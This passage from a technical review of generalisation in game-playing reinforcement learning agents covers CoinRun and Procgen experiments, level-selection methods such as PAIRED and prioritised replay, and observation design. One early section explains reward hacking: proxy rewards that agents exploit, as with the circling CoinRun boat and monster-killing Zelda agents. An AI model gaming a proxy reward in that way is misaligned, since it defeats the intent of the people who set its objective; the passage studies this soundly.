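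| Policy | Distance | Coins | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| With a detour | 95 | 10 | 95 | 115 |

These two policies are enough to make the rewards hackable. The main result of Skalse and colleagues is that, if the agent may choose its actions with any probabilities, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same return.

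The proof relies on the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of the expected number of times it takes each action in each state (discounted, if the returns are), with the rewards as weights. Small changes to a policy's probabilities can shift these counts in many directions, and if two returns use different weights, some of those shifts will raise one return and lower the other. In the example, a change that gains one tile and loses one coin raises the proxy return by 1 and lowers the true return by 1. Reducing the value of coins does not remove the conflict as long as some change loses enough coins for each tile it gains.

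Restricting attention to policies with nearly the best proxy return does not help, and neither does requiring policies to be nearly deterministic. On a finite set of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy almost always exists. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this theorem, which fails if the policies' visit counts all lie on one line.)

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean or skip each of three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for two of the rooms is harmless, but rewarding it for only one is not, because the robot would then get more reward for cleaning that room than for cleaning the other two. In such simple cases, a designer can leave things out of the reward if together they matter no more than any single thing it includes.

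A platform game could meet this condition if each checkpoint were worth 25 points to the designer and the level had 20 coins worth 1 point each. All 20 coins together would be worth less than one checkpoint, so a reward for checkpoints alone would never rank two deterministic policies the wrong way round. It could still misrank policies whose results depend on chance. In a level with one checkpoint, a policy that reaches it 52% of the time and collects no coins has a higher proxy return than one that reaches it 50% of the time and always collects every coin, even though the first policy's true return is 13 and the second's is 32.5.

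The layout of a level can also make a partial reward harmless. If the coins are evenly spaced along the only route and Mario cannot miss them, distance and coins rise together, and rewarding either one ranks behaviours the same way. The coins on the next level may lie on a side path, but a designer who sees only levels of the first kind has no sign that the reward is incomplete.

A harmless reward can still be insufficient. If two policies reach the same checkpoint, a reward for checkpoints alone does not favour the one that collects coins. MarI/O's fitness function went further and penalised the time spent collecting them.

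### From hackable to hacked

Under this definition, one pair of policies is enough to make two rewards hackable, even if training would never produce either policy. Skalse and colleagues say that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that hackability does not show whether the policy an agent learns is good or bad.

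*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to ordinary usage. The definition uses a reference policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. If the reference is an ordinary human player who races, the CoastRunners boat's circling in a lagoon would probably count as hacking. A MarI/O network that finishes the level without collecting coins would not be hacking if the reference is pressing buttons at random.

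Designers can also limit how far they optimise. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a rule for stopping before the true return starts to fall. The rule worked in every case, but stopping early lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. A flawed reward can also do damage without any hacking. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a middling reward for bad behaviour can stall training near that behaviour, even when better behaviour earns more.

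### What the theory predicts

More levels should shrink the generalisation gap, though they may also lower training return. Rainbow's results in Obstacle Tower fit this pattern. It is harder to tell from the theory how many levels are enough. Each additional level halves the number of false rules in the fork game, whereas halving the bound of Bertran and colleagues takes four times as many levels if $M$ stays the same. Researchers therefore have to find the number for each game through experiments that vary the number of levels.

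Giving the agent less information could help or hurt generalisation. Hiding 990 of the 1,000 irrelevant features in the fork game would reduce the expected number of false rules after five levels from 31 to 0.3. Hiding the sign would leave the false rules in place, so the agent could still be perfect in training but would do no better than guessing on new levels. Memory could also help or hurt, because it lets an agent both learn from a wrong turn and work out which training level it is in.

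A richer reward can correct a preference for distance over coins, but it cannot separate an agent that reads the sign from one that follows the cloud if both press the same buttons on every training level. Any reward computed from their play gives them the same return. An extra term can separate them only if it leads them to act differently in training. Extra terms may also introduce new conflicts with the true objective, although one method, potential-based shaping, adds rewards without changing which policies are best.

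Real games break several of these assumptions. The details of a level are rarely independent of the right action, since designers use coins to mark safe routes and generators place the goal on the same side every time. A learned rule based on such a pattern can be detected only on a distinguishing level, where following the rule and pursuing the intended goal lead to different outcomes. Hand-made levels are also not random draws, because later ones are usually harder and introduce new enemies.

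Networks also learn some rules more easily than others. Following a large arrow is easier to learn than checking whether the number of bricks is even, so an agent may learn to use the arrow sooner than the counting argument suggests, or it may come to rely on a conspicuous but irrelevant background. The inequalities of Bertran and colleagues describe the best policy for the training levels, and many agents never come close to that policy.

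Generalisation is easier in some games than in the theory's worst cases. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) considers environments whose rules and rewards change smoothly with a known quantity. An agent can then use experience from one setting to approximate what would happen in nearby ones, and the paper reports better generalisation from few training settings. This approach may suit a game that varies gravity or friction slightly, but it suits platform layouts less well because moving a ledge by one tile can make an easy jump impossible.

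## Experiments that vary the training levels

In experiments, agents have needed between several thousand and around 100,000 training levels, depending on the game and the network, before they played new levels as well as familiar ones. Most commercial games have far fewer levels, so the choice of training levels also matters. Several methods now choose or build levels automatically during training.

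### CoinRun: from 100 levels to an unlimited supply

Cobbe and colleagues trained every CoinRun agent for 256 million steps, so agents with more training levels played each level fewer times. The agent with an unlimited supply of levels played about two million different ones, nearly all of them only once. If the other agents played a similar number of episodes, the agent with 100 levels played each about 20,000 times, and the agent with 16,000 levels about 125 times.

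They ran the series with two networks. One had three convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, and the other was deeper. The table gives the percentage of levels finished, averaged over five repetitions.

| Training levels | Shallow network, training levels | Shallow network, new levels | Deep network, training levels | Deep network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
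| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks finished nearly all of those levels but only two thirds of new ones. The deep network improved much faster as the training set grew, and with 2,000 levels it did about as well on new levels as the shallow network did with unlimited training levels. Cobbe and colleagues remark that overfitting is still noticeable at 16,000 levels. This applies to the shallow network, which had a gap of 1.7 percentage points between training and new levels. The deep network's gap was 0.3 points, smaller than the variation between repetitions.

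As the number of training levels rose from 100 to 16,000, the gap shrank by a factor of about 20 for the shallow network and about 120 for the deep one. The bound of Bertran and colleagues shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of levels, if the policy's information about its levels stays the same. At that rate, the gap would have shrunk by a factor of about 13.

Two further games show that the number of training levels needed to generalise also depends on the task. In CoinRun-Platforms, several coins are scattered across a larger level, and the agent sometimes has to retrace its steps to find them. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting them all earns another 9. Cobbe and colleagues used a network with memory and trained it for two billion steps.

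| Training levels | Return on training levels | Return on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

The return on the training levels falls at first, as memorising them becomes harder, and then rises. Cobbe and colleagues explain the rise by the mixture of easy and hard levels in a large set, which helps the agent learn skills that work across its training levels too. The gap has almost closed at 6,400 levels, yet the return on new levels goes on to rise by another 40%. A researcher who watched only the gap would have stopped adding levels too early. (Two billion steps did not complete the training. With unlimited levels, the agent levelled off at about 20 points after roughly six billion steps, so some of the later rise may reflect faster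 learning.)

The other game, RandomMazes, has mazes up to 25 cells wide, and the agent sees only the 9-by-9 patch around it. After training on 16,000 mazes, agents finished 99.2% of those and 87.5% of new ones. The gap closed only at around 128,000 training mazes.

### Randomness instead of more levels

In 2018, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues tested whether making each attempt at a level different stops agents from memorising generated mazes. According to Cobbe and colleagues, they found that agents could memorise a large number of particular mazes. Two common precautions, random starts and "sticky actions" (the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action), often failed to prevent this.

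Cobbe and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on 500 levels and tested two ways of adding randomness. In one test they replaced some of the agents' actions with random ones, and in another they raised the bonus that PPO gives a policy for keeping its choices varied. Each change improved performance on new levels more than any of the other techniques they tried, which included penalising large weights and altering the images. They had little success combining randomness with those techniques, and do not know why.

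One possible reason for the difference between the two studies is that a random action disrupts a memorised sequence of button presses but has less effect on an agent that recognises where it is in a familiar maze and remembers the way from there.

### Games with a handful of levels

Making thousands of training levels requires a generator, but many games have only a few hand-made levels. In *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing*, Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana (2020) trained agents on one or two of the five levels in each of four simple games. They trained each agent for 50 million frames with advantage actor-critic (A2C), an older algorithm related to PPO, and then tested it on all five levels of its game. The table shows the percentage of attempts that the plain version of A2C won, with the training levels in bold.

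| Game | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens | **100** | 70 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Aliens | **97** | **97** | 22 | 0 | 3 |
| Missile Command | **100** | **100** | 0 | 2 | 100 |
| Missile Command | **100** | 0 | **100** | 0 | 100 |
| Zelda | **72** | 0 | 0 | 0 | **77** |

In Missile Command, the player has to stop missiles before they destroy cities. Both agents won 60% of their attempts overall, but they almost never won on two of the levels. Their wins came almost entirely from the two levels they had practised on and from level 4, which the player always wins because it has more cities than missiles. The game has no random events, and Balla and colleagues conclude that the agents had memorised a sequence of moves.

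The agents in Aliens did transfer to one new level. After training on level 0 alone, they won 70% of attempts on level 1, where the aliens look different and move slightly faster. The layouts of the later levels differ more, and adding a second training level did not consistently improve results on them.

Variety also made the simplified Zelda too hard for agents to learn. The game has three kinds of monster, which move at random and at different speeds. When Balla and colleagues trained agents on level 0, which has one kind of monster, and level 1, which has all three, the agents won at most 5% of attempts on any level, including the two training levels.

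Bergdahl, Sestini and Gisslén (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for High-Level Strategic Control in Tower Defense Games*, used somewhat larger sets. They studied *Plants vs. Zombies*, in which the player places plants on a grid to stop waves of zombies. The developers already had a scripted player for testing the game. The researchers kept the part of the script that carries out moves and trained an agent with PPO to choose among the script's four strategies: gathering resources, attacking, defending or preparing the ground for other plants. The agent could also wait.

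Each general agent was trained for 10,000 episodes on 5, 10 or 20 levels drawn at random from a set of 40. For comparison, a separate specialist was trained on each level.

| Player | Average success on all 40 levels |
|---|---|
| A specialist for each level | 57.1% |
| Scripted player | 48.0% |
| General agent, 5 training levels | 43.9% |
| General agent, 10 training levels | 42.9% |
| General agent, 20 training levels | 42.2% |
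| Random choice of strategy | 39.3% |

Training on more levels did not help, and the differences between the three general agents were much smaller than the variation between runs. Bergdahl and colleagues suggest that each level is a puzzle whose solution does not carry over to the others.

However, these averages include the training levels. The agent with 20 training levels would have averaged about 48% if it had matched the specialists on those levels and played no better than random on the other 20. It averaged 42%, so it probably had not mastered even its training levels. Each specialist had 10,000 episodes on its level, whereas this agent had about 500 per level. On the four levels for which Bergdahl and colleagues plot the training, specialists needed between 400 and 1,500 episodes to overtake the scripted player. The general agents may have had too little practice, so their results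 are weak evidence about transfer.

The choice of levels also makes the differences between agents look smaller. Random choice succeeded in more than 90% of attempts on ten of the 40 levels, and neither the scripted player nor the specialists ever succeeded on another five. That leaves only about 25 levels that could distinguish a good agent from a bad one.

### What a Procgen gap measures

In 2020, Karl Cobbe and three co-authors extended the CoinRun approach to Procgen, a collection of 16 games. In the common protocol for its easy setting, an agent trains on 200 levels of a game for 25 million steps and then plays other levels from the same generator. Judging by the CoinRun curves, 200 levels are far too few to close the gap between training and test performance. This is useful in a benchmark because it leaves room for better methods to show an improvement.

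Keshari questions how researchers interpret these scores. His miner results showed that the same agent can score well when its actions are sampled and badly when it always takes the most likely one. In heist, that choice can also make the gap between training and new levels misleading. The agents trained for 8 million steps had a gap of 1.54 points with sampling and 0.71 with the most likely action. With the most likely action, however, they scored below random play on both the training levels and the new ones, so the smaller gap isn't evidence of better generalisation.

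Keshari suggests that a trained agent can play worse than chance because always taking the likeliest action can make it repeat a failing move indefinitely, whereas random play eventually does something else. He also tested another explanation. Several of Procgen's 15 actions often do the same thing, so a policy might split its preference for moving left among three actions and end up making a less favoured move that only one action produces. Adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing did not raise the scores in miner or heist, which makes the second explanation less likely but does not prove the first.

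Duplicate actions also distort a common check on whether training has finished. Researchers often look at the policy's entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{a} \pi(a)\,\ln \pi(a),$$

which is zero when the policy always picks the same action and $\ln 15 \approx 2.71$ when all 15 are equally likely. High entropy suggests that the agent is still undecided. But a policy that always moves left, and divides its choices equally among three buttons that do so, has an entropy of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ despite having no doubt about what to do. Keshari found that between 32% and 66% of the entropy in his eight games came from such duplicates. A check on raw entropy, with thresholds he set himself, would have flagged the agents in six of the games as possibly unfinished. In four of those six, they clearly outperformed random play on new levels.

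To find out how others measure the gap, he inspected the published code of 12 Procgen projects. Eleven tested agents on new levels, and all eleven sampled the actions of agents trained with methods like PPO. In nine of them, the test code doesn't set this explicitly but inherits it from elsewhere in the program. Six also reported a running average over episodes played during training, which mixes results from several versions of the policy.

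Many older comparisons still hold despite these findings. If a paper tests two methods on the same levels and with the same way of picking actions, the method that scored higher still did better under those conditions. Keshari does not claim that any published number is wrong. His findings matter more when a reader compares gaps from different papers, or when the agents hardly outperform chance.

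Heist is the clearest case. Keshari's agents did no better on its new levels than random play, which earned 3.15 points. The PPO agents in the original Procgen paper ended near 2 points, by his reading of its curves, though under a different protocol. In such a game, a smaller gap between scores on training and new levels may mean only that one agent memorised less. Keshari's own comparison of two network designs has this problem. One design had a significantly smaller gap in heist after 25 million steps, but both did about as well as random play on new levels.

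Scores expressed as a percentage of PPO's, like those of Raileanu and Fergus, are also hard to interpret in such games. If a random player and PPO both earn 3 points and another method earns 6, that method looks twice as good as PPO, but PPO has learned nothing that carries over to new levels, so the ratio has no useful meaning.

Random play is a low baseline. The original Procgen paper also used a policy trained without visual input, which earns 5 of the 10 available points in CoinRun, compared with 3.28 for Keshari's random player. An agent can evidently finish about half the levels without seeing the screen. The 67% in the original CoinRun experiment, whose levels may differ somewhat, is therefore less impressive than it looks, although the steady improvement with more training levels is far too large to be due to chance.

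Keshari worked alone, covered half of Procgen's games, and trained fairly weak agents. On new levels, his agents trained for 8 million steps scored on average about a fifth of the way from the blind policy's score to the maximum.

### Choosing levels by hand

In Seaquest, the last game Balla and colleagues tested, replacing one training level had a larger effect than adding one. Their version resembles the Atari game in which evolved agents ignored their oxygen and drowned. The player wins by surviving, and earns 1,000 points for bringing four divers to the surface at once. Divers appear five times as often on level 3 as on the other levels.

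| Training levels | Wins on level 1 | Wins on level 2 | Wins on level 4 | Average score on level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 75% | 5% | 804 |
| 0 and 1 | 82% | 70% | 10% | 411 |
| 0 and 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5,333 |

Level 3 probably helped because agents there often reached the surface with four divers by accident and could learn from the reward. The trip also refills the oxygen, so an agent that has learned to fetch divers can survive on levels where it would rarely have discovered the behaviour. The table leaves out one of the three training runs on levels 0 and 3 because its agent failed to learn, so the result is less reliable than the perfect scores make it look.

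Justesen and colleagues (2018) trained agents on generated levels, starting with easy ones and making them harder as the agent improved. According to Cobbe and colleagues, these agents regularly overfitted to the distribution of levels they had trained on, and their success on levels made by people depended strongly on which generator had supplied the training levels. An unlimited supply of generated levels helps only with levels similar to those the generator makes. Experiments on CoinRun could not show this, because its test levels come from the same generator as its training levels.

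### Choosing levels by estimated regret

Raising the difficulty step by step requires someone to define what makes a level difficult. Unsupervised environment design avoids this by looking for levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the best possible return and the agent's return. Regret is low both on easy levels, where the agent already gets nearly the best possible return, and on impossible levels, where even the best player gets nothing.

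The theoretical argument treats training as a game between a teacher, who picks the level $c$, and an agent with policy $\pi$. If $\pi_c^*$ is the best policy for level $c$, the agent tries to reach

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{c}\,\left[R(\pi_c^*, c) - R(\pi, c)\right].$$

If the agent and the level generator reach an equilibrium, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. The agent can then finish every level that can be finished, provided that finishing a level always gives at least as much reward as the agent can get on an impossible one. Training is not guaranteed to reach this equilibrium, though. Nobody knows the best policy for a new level, so in practice all of these methods have to estimate regret, as Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*.

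PAIRED estimates regret with a second agent, called the antagonist. A teacher network builds a level, the student and the antagonist both play it, and the teacher's reward is the antagonist's return minus the student's. The teacher therefore learns to build levels that the antagonist can finish and the student cannot. If a level is impossible, neither agent earns anything and the teacher gets no reward. The teacher receives its reward only after placing every wall and object, so it has difficulty learning which of them made the level useful. It also tends to build levels that are too similar to one another.

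Prioritised level replay selects training levels without a teacher network. In some rounds, the program generates random levels, lets the agent play them, and stores those with the highest estimated regret. In the other rounds, the agent replays stored levels. ACCEL also evolves the levels while the agent learns by reinforcement. The program makes small random changes to stored levels, so that a useful level can lead to other useful ones.

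According to Mead and colleagues, the replay methods generally did better than trained teachers in earlier experiments. But those experiments used fairly small environments, where a random generator produces useful levels often enough.

Prioritised level replay usually estimates regret with one of two formulas. The first compares the agent's best return so far on the level, $R_{\max}$, with the return $\hat V(s_t)$ that its value function predicts at each step:

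$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\left(R_{\max} - \hat V(s_t)\right).$$

The second averages the advantage $A_t$, which measures how much better play turned out than predicted, and counts disappointments as zero:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\max(0, A_t).$$

Both formulas can miss the levels from which the agent could learn most. Suppose a coin is worth 10 points, a perfect player always gets it, and the agent gets it in 5% of attempts. Without discounting, the true regret is 9.5. If the agent plays the level five times, there is a 77% chance that it never reaches the coin. In that case $R_{\max}$ is zero, so the first formula gives at most zero. The second also tends to give a low score, because the agent has hardly ever done better than predicted. Both scores are then similar to those of an impossible level.

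Mead and colleagues illustrate the problem with mazes that contain a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the agent can walk around the door, which then works like any other wall. The mazes where it has to fetch the key first are the hardest, but random generation rarely produces them and the usual formulas often fail to identify them.

Another method, sampling for learnability, replaces regret with the score $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of attempts in which the agent finishes the level. The invented coin level shows how much the two criteria differ.

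| Agent finishes the level | True regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Never, though it is possible | 10 | 0 |
| 5% of the time | 9.5 | 0.05 |
| 50% of the time | 5 | 0.25 |
| 95% of the time | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Learnability favours levels that the agent finishes about half the time, where it sees both successes and failures. Mead and colleagues acknowledge that agents trained this way perform well, but accurately estimating $p$, the probability that the agent finishes a level, takes many more attempts per level.

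Their own estimate, maximised negative advantage, looks for attempts that seemed promising and then went wrong. For a stretch of $n$ steps beginning at step $t$, it is

$$\hat G_t^{(n)} = \hat V_n^{\max}(s_t) - \left(\sum_{k=t}^{t+n-1}\gamma^{k-t} r_k + \gamma^n \hat V(s_{t+n})\right).$$

The part in brackets is the reward the agent collected over the stretch plus the return it could still expect at the end. $\hat V_n^{\max}$ is the highest value this sum reached along the way. Suppose the value function predicts 4 points at the start of a level and 8 points just before the last obstacle, where the character dies. Over the whole attempt, without discounting, the estimate at the start is 8. The formula that leaves out disappointments gives zero if it is also applied to the whole attempt.

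An impossible level can look promising too, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never finished. This also gives a zero to possible levels the agent has not finished yet, so the agent must finish a hard level at least once by luck before that level can score above zero.

Mead and colleagues combine the estimate with a teacher that builds each level while the student explores it. The teacher receives rewards along the way and does not have to learn from parts of the level that the student never sees. They report that the combination consistently outperformed earlier methods, particularly in large environments, and that the new estimate also improved the replay methods. The comparison supports their criticism of the older formulas, at least in environments where a small share of levels is much harder than the rest.

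### Evolving levels and agents together

POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which Wang, Lehman and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps a population of levels and gives each one its own agent. They developed it for a simulated two-legged walker. Dharna, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula*, study a version for video games called PINSKY. Both repeat the same cycle:

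1. The program makes new levels by randomly changing existing ones, and gives each a copy of its parent level's agent.
2. It discards new levels that are too easy or too hard. If the population grows too large (more than 30 pairs in PINSKY), it removes the oldest pairs.
3. Each agent trains on its own level for a while.
4. At regular intervals, every agent plays every level. If a visiting agent beats the resident one, a copy of the visitor takes its place.

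The last step lets an agent start on one level with what it learned on another. Dharna and colleagues report that, in earlier experiments, neither standard reinforcement learning nor evolution could solve POET's complex levels without this step.

PINSKY's game is another simplified Zelda, in which the agent has to carry a key to a door while monsters chase it. By default, PINSKY trains the agents with differential evolution, an evolutionary algorithm. It rejects a level as too easy if a random player can win it, and as too hard if a planner with a copy of the game cannot.

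The game's own reward gives 1 point for each monster killed, 1 for the key and 1 for opening the door. On a level with three monsters, killing them all earns 3 points, while fetching the key and opening the door without killing any monsters earns 2. Dharna and colleagues found that the agents favoured killing monsters over winning. The reward also interfered with the exchange of agents between levels. An agent that killed two monsters could replace one that had killed only one, even though it got no closer to the door.

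They compared this with a reward based on winning. If an episode ends after $n$ of at most 500 steps,

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{n}{500} & \text{if the agent wins,} \\[2ex] -1 + \dfrac{n}{500} & \text{if it dies.} \end{cases}$$

A win at step 100 gives a reward of 0.8, and a death at step 100 gives -0.8. A win never earns less than a death, and killing monsters increases the reward only if it helps the agent win or survive. The table shows the share of levels that the agents solved in each run.

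| Levels | Game's own reward | Reward for winning | Reward for winning, no difficulty test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One door | 62% | 90%, 83% | 61% |
| Several doors | 13%, 8% | 29% | 10% |

The reward for winning increased the share in both versions of the game, and dropping the difficulty test undid most or all of the improvement. Without that test, the levels became much more alike, and some may have been impossible. Dharna and colleagues ran each condition only once or twice, and each run produced its own levels, so the agents faced different challenges.

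These figures do not measure performance on unseen levels, because agents had trained on the levels they solved. PINSKY did not produce a single agent that could solve all of them. Such an agent would have taken over all 30 levels, and the replacements would have stopped. The agents remained specialists, much like the most successful ones in *Plants vs. Zombies*. Dharna and colleagues suspect that giving the network a view of the whole map that does not move with the character may have prevented a more general policy.

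### Evolution and reinforcement learning

None of these experiments compares evolution with reinforcement learning on the same training and unseen levels. The CoinRun and Procgen results come from PPO, and those of Balla and colleagues come from the related algorithm A2C. Dharna and colleagues tried PPO and several evolutionary algorithms in preliminary work on PINSKY, but do not report how the algorithms compared. There is no obvious reason why evolution would overfit less when selecting on only a few levels.

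The two methods differ in how much play they need to train on many levels. Evolution has to rank whole networks, and a network may score well because it drew easy levels. For a network that finishes half of all levels, the standard error of its measured completion rate is 50 percentage points after one level and 5 points after 100. If each network in a population of 300, the size used in MarI/O, played 100 levels, each generation would take 30,000 attempts. The two million episodes that the CoinRun agents played would cover about 67 generations, twice as many as MarI/O reportedly needed to learn a single level.

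## Experiments that vary what the agent can sense

An agent cannot learn to respond to something it cannot sense, however many levels it trains on. But sensing more can also make it perform worse on new levels, because details such as timers and clouds may correlate with the right action only in the training levels. Researchers have tested both effects by changing what the agent observes while keeping the training levels and the reward the same.

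When the full state of the game is $s$, the agent observes $\phi(s)$, and a policy without memory chooses its action from $\phi(s)$ alone. If $\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2)$, the policy has to treat the two states alike, however long it trains. Leaving something out of the observation is therefore harmless only if the right action never depends on it. MarI/O's grid doesn't meet this condition, because a −1 may be an enemy or a platform, and the two can require different actions.

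### The size of the window

In *Super Mario Evolution*, Togelius, Karakovskiy and colleagues (2009) evolved neural networks to play a Mario game with different amounts of the screen as input. The networks learned to clear individual easy levels without much trouble, but they did poorly on unseen levels and made little use of the larger inputs.

In *A Comparison of Genetic Algorithms using Super Mario Bros*, an undergraduate report that was not peer reviewed, Foley and Kuhn (2015) compared three windows of tiles centred on Mario. Each tile had one input for a block and another for an enemy. Two further inputs showed whether Mario was on the ground and whether he could jump.

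| Window | Inputs | Connections in a new NEAT network | Possible input patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 20 | 120 | about 1 million |
| 5 × 5 | 52 | 312 | about 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 7 × 7 | 100 | 600 | about 10³⁰ |

Foley and Kuhn evolved NEAT networks and behaviour trees, which are branching sets of yes/no questions, such as whether an enemy is directly ahead, that end in buttons to press. Fitness was the distance Mario covered on 25 training levels, 20 easy and 5 hard. They then tested the best agent from each run on 1,000 new easy levels and 1,000 new hard ones.

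With both methods, the agents with 3 × 3 windows got furthest on the easy levels and those with 7 × 7 windows got least far. On the hard levels, the order was reversed for the behaviour trees, and the 7 × 7 tree got further than any other agent. But all six agents did badly there. In 6,000 attempts between them, they finished only one hard level, which the 7 × 7 tree completed.

A small window helps on easy levels because the nearest tiles are usually enough to choose the next move. Most 3 × 3 patterns on a new level will have appeared in training, whereas a 7 × 7 pattern is more likely to be new. Foley and Kuhn add that unfamiliar patterns are a particular problem for NEAT networks. Theirs kept all their initial connections from inputs to outputs, so a block three tiles away could influence every button. A behaviour tree uses only the inputs it checks, and on the easy levels the trees beat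 the NEAT networks at every window size.

Some NEAT agents stopped in the middle of easy levels. On one level, the 7 × 7 agent crouched on a block 6% of the way through and stayed there until time ran out. A policy without memory or randomness can get stuck like this whenever nothing around the character changes.

A small window hides information that the agent needs on hard levels, such as the width of a gap. From the edge of a gap, a 3 × 3 window shows only that the next column is empty, while a 7 × 7 window shows the next three columns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of gaps need a short jump and the rest need a long one, and that the wrong jump is fatal. An agent that cannot see the width does best by always making a short jump. It survives a level with two gaps 81% of the time and a level with fifteen gaps 21% of the time. Its chances fall further if wide gaps are more common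 on hard levels.

The evidence for both effects is thin, since Foley and Kuhn report one run for each combination. The 7 × 7 NEAT run also ran out of memory after more than ten days, at generation 457 of a planned 1,000, and its low scores may partly reflect the missing generations. The 3 × 3 and 7 × 7 trees are easier to compare. They did about equally well on the training levels, so the 7 × 7 tree's weaker results on new easy levels probably reflect poorer transfer. The 5 × 5 trees are harder to interpret, because their fitness stayed below 20% for 997 generations and then jumped to 75.3%.

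### Identifying the nearest object

An extra input can also remove an ambiguity. In *Evolving Mario to Maximize Coin Score Using Neat and Novelty*, Mario could earn coins by walking through a coin, jumping into a box from below, landing on an enemy called a Goomba, ducking at the entrance to a hidden room, or touching the finish flag. The basic network's three inputs were his coin total, the horizontal distance to the nearest of these objects, and a signal that he had stopped moving sideways. A Goomba two tiles to the right therefore gave the same distance reading as a coin two tiles to the right, although walking into the Goomba killed Mario.

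The students then added a fourth input that identified the kind of object. In a small level with coin boxes, NEAT found a hidden room in 2 of 10 runs without this sensor and in 9 of 10 with it. Novelty search had the same success rates. If the sensor made no difference, a gap of this size would appear by chance about once in 180 comparisons. NEAT's average best score also rose from 19% of the available coins to 48%.

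The sensor mattered much less in a version of the level without coin boxes. All runs there found a hidden room with or without the sensor, and adding it raised NEAT's average best score only from 83% to 88%. The students say the sensor mostly sped up evolution and did not lead to new behaviour. Each run lasted just 30 generations, so the runs that failed without the sensor might have succeeded later.

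Every network played the same unchanging level, so the experiment does not test transfer. The sensor could also help on new levels, because a rule such as "duck when the nearest object is a hidden entrance" would work wherever the entrance was. But in this level, a network could also find the room by ducking at a memorised moment.

### Centring and rotating the view

In many 2D games the screen shows a fixed map and the character moves around on it. The agent has to find a small group of pixels that represents its character and work out where everything else is in relation to it. Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, tested whether the program could do this part of the work in advance. They shifted the image to put the character in the centre, rotated it so that the character always faced up, or cropped it to the character's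 surroundings. (When they rotated the view, they also converted the agent's chosen direction back to the original map.)

They trained agents with A2C on four games from the GVGAI collection. Three of the games had only five training levels. The fourth, Simple Zelda, had 1,190 training levels in which a key and a door were always to the left of the starting point, and 1,190 test levels in which both were to the right. The table shows the percentage of attempts the agents won on new levels, averaged over three training runs.

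| View | Simple Zelda | Zelda | Boulder Dash | Solarfox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 49.0 |
| Rotated | 70.5 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Centred | 3.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 86.1 |
| Centred and rotated | 49.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 55.1 |
| Centred and cropped | 14.9 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 90.7 |
| Centred, cropped and rotated | 62.9 | 22.0 | 1.0 | 86.4 |

With the original view, agents won every attempt on the training levels of Simple Zelda and none on the test levels. They had learned to go left, where the key always was in the training levels. Rotating the view helped because the character started each episode facing a random direction. When it faced down, the program turned the map upside down, so a key on the left of the map appeared on the right. The agent therefore practised with the key on either side of its view.

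Rotation did not work at first. According to Ye and colleagues, the agent could still tell which way the map had originally faced from the pixels of the rotated character, and it kept memorising the way to the key. When they replaced the character with a plain coloured square, performance on new levels improved in every experiment. Replacing all the other objects with squares as well did not improve it further.

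In Zelda, all three changes together raised the win rate on new levels from 0.4% to 22% but lowered it on the training levels from 76.7% to 65.7%, as one would expect if the agents relied less on memorised layouts. In Solarfox, where a spaceship collects gems and must avoid bullets and the edges of the map, centring accounted for most of the improvement. Distances between the ship and these objects matter, and a centred view shows them directly. Rotation alone hurt performance in Solarfox, including on the training levels, where the win rate fell from 87.7% to 29.5%.

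None of the views helped much in Boulder Dash. The character has to collect ten diamonds and then go to the exit, but the observation does not show how many it has collected. The agent therefore cannot always tell whether to look for another diamond or go to the exit. Agents with the original view won only 19% of attempts on the training levels, so they had learned little that could transfer to new ones. Ye and colleagues suggest adding a visible counter or using a network with memory.

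### Local and global views together

Cropping hides anything far away, such as an exit or an approaching enemy. In *Reinforcement Learning with Dual-Observation for General Video Game Playing*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) therefore gave the agent two views at once, one of the whole map centred on the character and one of only the 5 × 5 tiles around it. They reasoned that two levels are more likely to share small local arrangements than a whole layout.

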